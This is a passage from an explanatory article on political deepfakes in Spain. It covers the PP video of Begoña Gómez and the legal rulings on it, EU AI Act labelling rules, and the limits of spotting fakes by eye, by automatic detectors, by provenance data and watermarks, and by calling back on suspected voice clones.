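On 28 October Sánchez revealed in a podcast interview that Gómez had filed a complaint over the use of her image. He called the PP's use of AI irresponsible and accused the party of using stalkers' techniques, according to El Español's *Begoña Gómez denuncia al PP por suplantar su imagen en el vídeo* (2026). The PP replied ironically by asking whether the Socialists had also reported Leire Díez, a former party member, Cruz Martín wrote in *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo*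 (2026).

On 19 November the Central Electoral Board dismissed the Socialists' complaint about the video, according to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026). Crónica Central's *Un juzgado cita al PP a conciliación por un vídeo de IA* (2026) reports that a civil court in Madrid summoned the PP to a conciliation hearing over Díez's separate claim of impersonation. Such a hearing is an attempt at a settlement, so the summons isn't a sign that the court thinks she is right.

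On 3 December a judge refused to take up Gómez's complaint. She found no harassment, humiliation or criminal offence of any kind, according to Público's *Una jueza rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez al PP* (2026). Pozas (2026) reported in *El juzgado rechaza la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP* that the judge ruled out harassment partly because Gómez had taken part in the Socialist campaign, which showed that her life had not changed. The decision is two days old, and complainants can normally appeal.

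The judge's point about Gómez's life makes legal sense, since the Spanish harassment offence generally requires conduct that alters the victim's daily life. The awkward result is that a woman who keeps appearing in public despite a fake will find harassment harder to prove than one who stays at home.

The judge decided only whether there was a crime to investigate. Gómez could still bring a civil claim over her image, but the 1982 law allows caricatures of public figures that follow social custom, and the PP would surely rely on that. The reform of that law might have helped her, but it almost certainly lapsed with the election.

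### Does a political deepfake need a label?

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has in most cases required people and organisations that use AI to make a deepfake to disclose that the content is artificial. Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt. A party that makes a campaign video is not acting in a personal capacity, so the duty should cover the PP.

The Act defines "deepfake" more narrowly than everyday speech does. The content must resemble real people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic to a viewer. A party could therefore argue that its video was too obviously artificial to count. That argument is stronger for Trump dressed as a Jedi than for a realistic copy of someone's face and voice.

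Makers of evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works must still disclose artificial content, but they can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the work, for example in the credits. Rodríguez Corchado (2026), in *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*, presents the court's decision as protection for electoral satire, whereas Barrionuevo (2026), in *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP*, writes of political criticism and freedom of expression. The difference matters because the lighter disclosure duty covers satire and similar works but doesn't mention political criticism. Under either description, a video that is lawful speech can still need a label.

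The notice must be clear and distinguishable, and viewers must get it by the first time they see the content. Small print like that on the Ciudadanos image might fail this test today, although the duty did not yet apply in 2024. Breaking the rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In an election, slow enforcement is a bigger weakness than the size of the fine, because an authority can take months to decide and the vote may be only weeks away.

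### Looking for visible flaws

Image generators learn what pictures tend to look like rather than anatomy or optics as such, so they can produce details that look right individually but make no sense together. Hands were the famous example, because fingers overlap and bend in so many ways.

In April 2023 the Spanish newspaper ABC (2023) published a typical list of tips from an expert, Nadia McGowan, who suggested looking for a face whose skin tone differs from the rest of the body, faulty hands and teeth, double eyebrows or chins, and backgrounds blurrier than in a real photo. *If it were AI, would you complAIn?*, from the Spanish university science page UMH Sapiens, adds columns that don't reach the ground and distant figures that look distorted when zoomed in.

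Shadows can reveal a fake because light travels in straight lines. In a photo lit by a single lamp, lines drawn from points on a shadow through the matching points on the object should all meet at the lamp. If they don't, the image is suspect, unless there was a second lamp. The test requires a ruler and sharp shadows, and few people can do it by eye.

Lip movement is a useful check on video because nobody can say *m*, *b* or *p* without closing their lips. If the mouth stays open on those sounds, somebody may have replaced the voice. But a bad connection or ordinary dubbing produces the same mismatch, and newer deepfake programs match the lips to these sounds much better.

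Advice on spotting fakes goes out of date quickly. Telefónica's *What is a deepfake and how to detect it?* says that a good fake takes several hours of work, so fake videos usually last only a few seconds. That was reasonable when people made fakes by training a face-swap program, but it is bad advice now because a reader might trust a video simply for being long. Six-fingered hands have mostly disappeared from fakes too. A clear flaw is still a good reason to suspect a picture, but one without flaws could still come from a recent generator.

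Studies suggest that people are poor at spotting fakes, though training helps a little. Roca and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements. Participants were right 62% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing, and did best with portraits and worse with landscapes. They knew they were being tested, so someone scrolling through a news feed would probably do worse.

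Gray and colleagues (2025) tested how well 664 participants could spot realistic AI-generated faces. Without training, ordinary people correctly identified only 31% of the fakes. Even "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, managed just 41%. Both results are worse than guessing, so the fakes tended to look more real than the real faces. Five minutes of training on common flaws, such as odd hair and the wrong number of teeth, raised the figures to 51% and 64%. This is the best evidence for teaching people about flaws, but the training covered the mistakes of one older type of generator, and newer ones make different mistakes.

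General experience with images may not help people much in spotting fakes. Domínguez Rigo and Alonso Garrido (2025), in *Detection of images generated by artificial intelligence, literacy visual and disinformation*, showed one real and one AI-generated image to two groups, one with more visual training than the other, and both groups struggled. This is only weak evidence, because two images are far too few to estimate anyone's accuracy. People also tend to overrate their ability to spot fakes. *Deepfakes and Fact-checking* cites experiments in which participants believed they could detect manipulated videos but were not particularly good at it.

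Pastor reported that even Hany Farid can no longer identify deepfakes by eye, though he can still measure shadows and analyse files with software. Most voters have only their eyes, so it would be unreasonable to expect them to do better than he does.

### Checking the source and the context

Checking the source works even when the picture is perfect, because a fake event leaves no other evidence. If a prime minister really made a shocking announcement at a rally, reporters and audience members will have filmed it from other angles. *Real or fake?*, a checklist from the Catalan university UOC, recommends researching the author, using fact-checking sites, and comparing the clip with other videos of the same person and with official sources.

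Searching for a clip's source can be much easier than studying its pixels, as the PP video shows. Someone who received only the Gómez line in a messaging group could search for her name and find within minutes that the clip came from a party video made with AI. They would then know that she hadn't said the words, though not whether the allegation about the chair was fair.

This method is weakest in the first hours after a clip appears, before anyone has checked it. It also works badly for supposed leaks, because a forger can explain the lack of other recordings by claiming that the conversation was private and recorded secretly. Ten websites may have copied the same story from one post, so the number of reports means little unless someone has confirmed the story independently.

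Reverse image search automates part of checking a picture. A search engine turns the picture into a numerical fingerprint and looks for similar fingerprints among the images it has indexed. Hive Mind's *How to identify an image created by artificial intelligence* recommends searching with Google, TinEye and Yandex, and suggests reading the comments under a post for links to the original. For a video, people can search with a screenshot of one frame.

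The search is very good at finding the real photo behind an altered one. It also catches genuine old photos passed off as new, a common trick that needs no AI. It is much less useful for an image generated entirely by AI, because there is no earlier original to find. If it finds nothing, the picture could be fake, but it could equally be a genuine photo taken that morning.

### Why a good detector can still be mostly wrong

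Automatic detectors are programs trained on large collections of real and fake files. They can pick up patterns that people can't see, such as the regularities that some generators leave in an image's fine noise. But messaging apps compress files, which destroys some of the fine detail, and a new generator may leave traces that weren't in the detector's training data.

Chandra and colleagues tested this in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025). They collected fakes that had circulated on social media and other sites in 2024, including 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, and ran leading open-source detectors on them. They measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real file. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The detectors' AUC was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than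 on older test collections, so some did little better than guessing. Commercial detectors did better, but were still less accurate than the researchers estimated human forensic analysts to be.

Even a detector that performs well can produce mostly false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 images, of which 20 are fake, and its detector catches 95% of fakes but wrongly flags 5% of real images. It will flag 19 fakes and 49 of the 980 real images, so only 28% of its 68 alarms will be correct.

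The general formula is

share of alarms that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of images that are fake, s is the share of fakes that the detector catches, and f is the share of real images that it wrongly flags. With the same detector and 500 fakes among the 1,000 images, 95% of the alarms would be right. So a company that advertises "95% accuracy" has told its customers very little about how far to trust an alarm.

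The detector is more useful for clearing images. In the example, only one of the 932 images it passes is fake. The newsroom could also send the 68 flagged images to a second, equally accurate detector. If the two made their mistakes independently, about 88% of the images that both flagged would be fake. In practice, they often make mistakes on the same files, such as heavily compressed ones, so the real gain would be smaller.

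False alarms can also do political harm. A politician facing a genuine, damaging recording can point to a detector's mistake and call the recording fake. The American law professors Danielle Citron and Robert Chesney call this benefit the "liar's dividend". Detectors can also miss misleading edits. The European network of fact-checkers EFCSN (2024) distinguishes AI-generated content from content digitally altered to change its message, with or without AI. A real speech with one sentence cut out may be misleading yet contain no trace of AI. The network's view that detection tools are not enough on their own seems right.

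### What provenance data can prove

Provenance data is information attached to a file about how the file was made. To create a signed record, the camera or editing program computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key and compute the hash again from the file. If someone has changed even one pixel without signing a new record, the new hash won't match the signed one.

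This can be strong evidence that a file hasn't changed since a particular device or company signed it. It doesn't show that the scene was genuine, since a camera will sign a photo of a screen showing a deepfake. Signed records are also easily lost, because screenshots don't copy them and many platforms have removed them on upload.

A hidden watermark lasts better because it is in the picture itself. The generator makes tiny changes to many pixels, and detection software looks for the pattern. The watermark usually survives some cropping and compression, although heavy editing can weaken or remove it. The AI Act requires companies to make their generators mark output in a machine-readable way, and the Digital Omnibus gave companies a few more months to comply for systems already on the market. This will help people identify fakes from mainstream services, but those who run a downloaded model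 on their own computer can often switch the watermark off, so a missing watermark doesn't show that a picture is real.

### When the voice may be a clone

Listening is not a reliable way to detect a cloned voice. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) played listeners recordings of real people and of their clones. Listeners thought a clone and the real voice belonged to the same person about 80% of the time, and correctly identified a clone as AI-generated only about 60% of the time.

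Calling back works because it doesn't depend on how the voice sounds. A forger can copy a voice and can often fake the number on the screen, but doesn't normally control the real person's phone. The person who received the call should hang up and dial a number they already had. UOC likewise recommends checking suspicious private messages with the sender through a separate trusted channel.

Calling back fails as a check if a criminal has taken over the real person's phone number, or if that person doesn't answer and the caller is demanding money at once. Asking the caller a question that only the real person could answer can help then, as long as the answer isn't on social media. Voters who get a recorded message from a party leader can't call the leader back to check it. Those who heard the fake Biden could have asked their local election office whether anything about the vote had changed.
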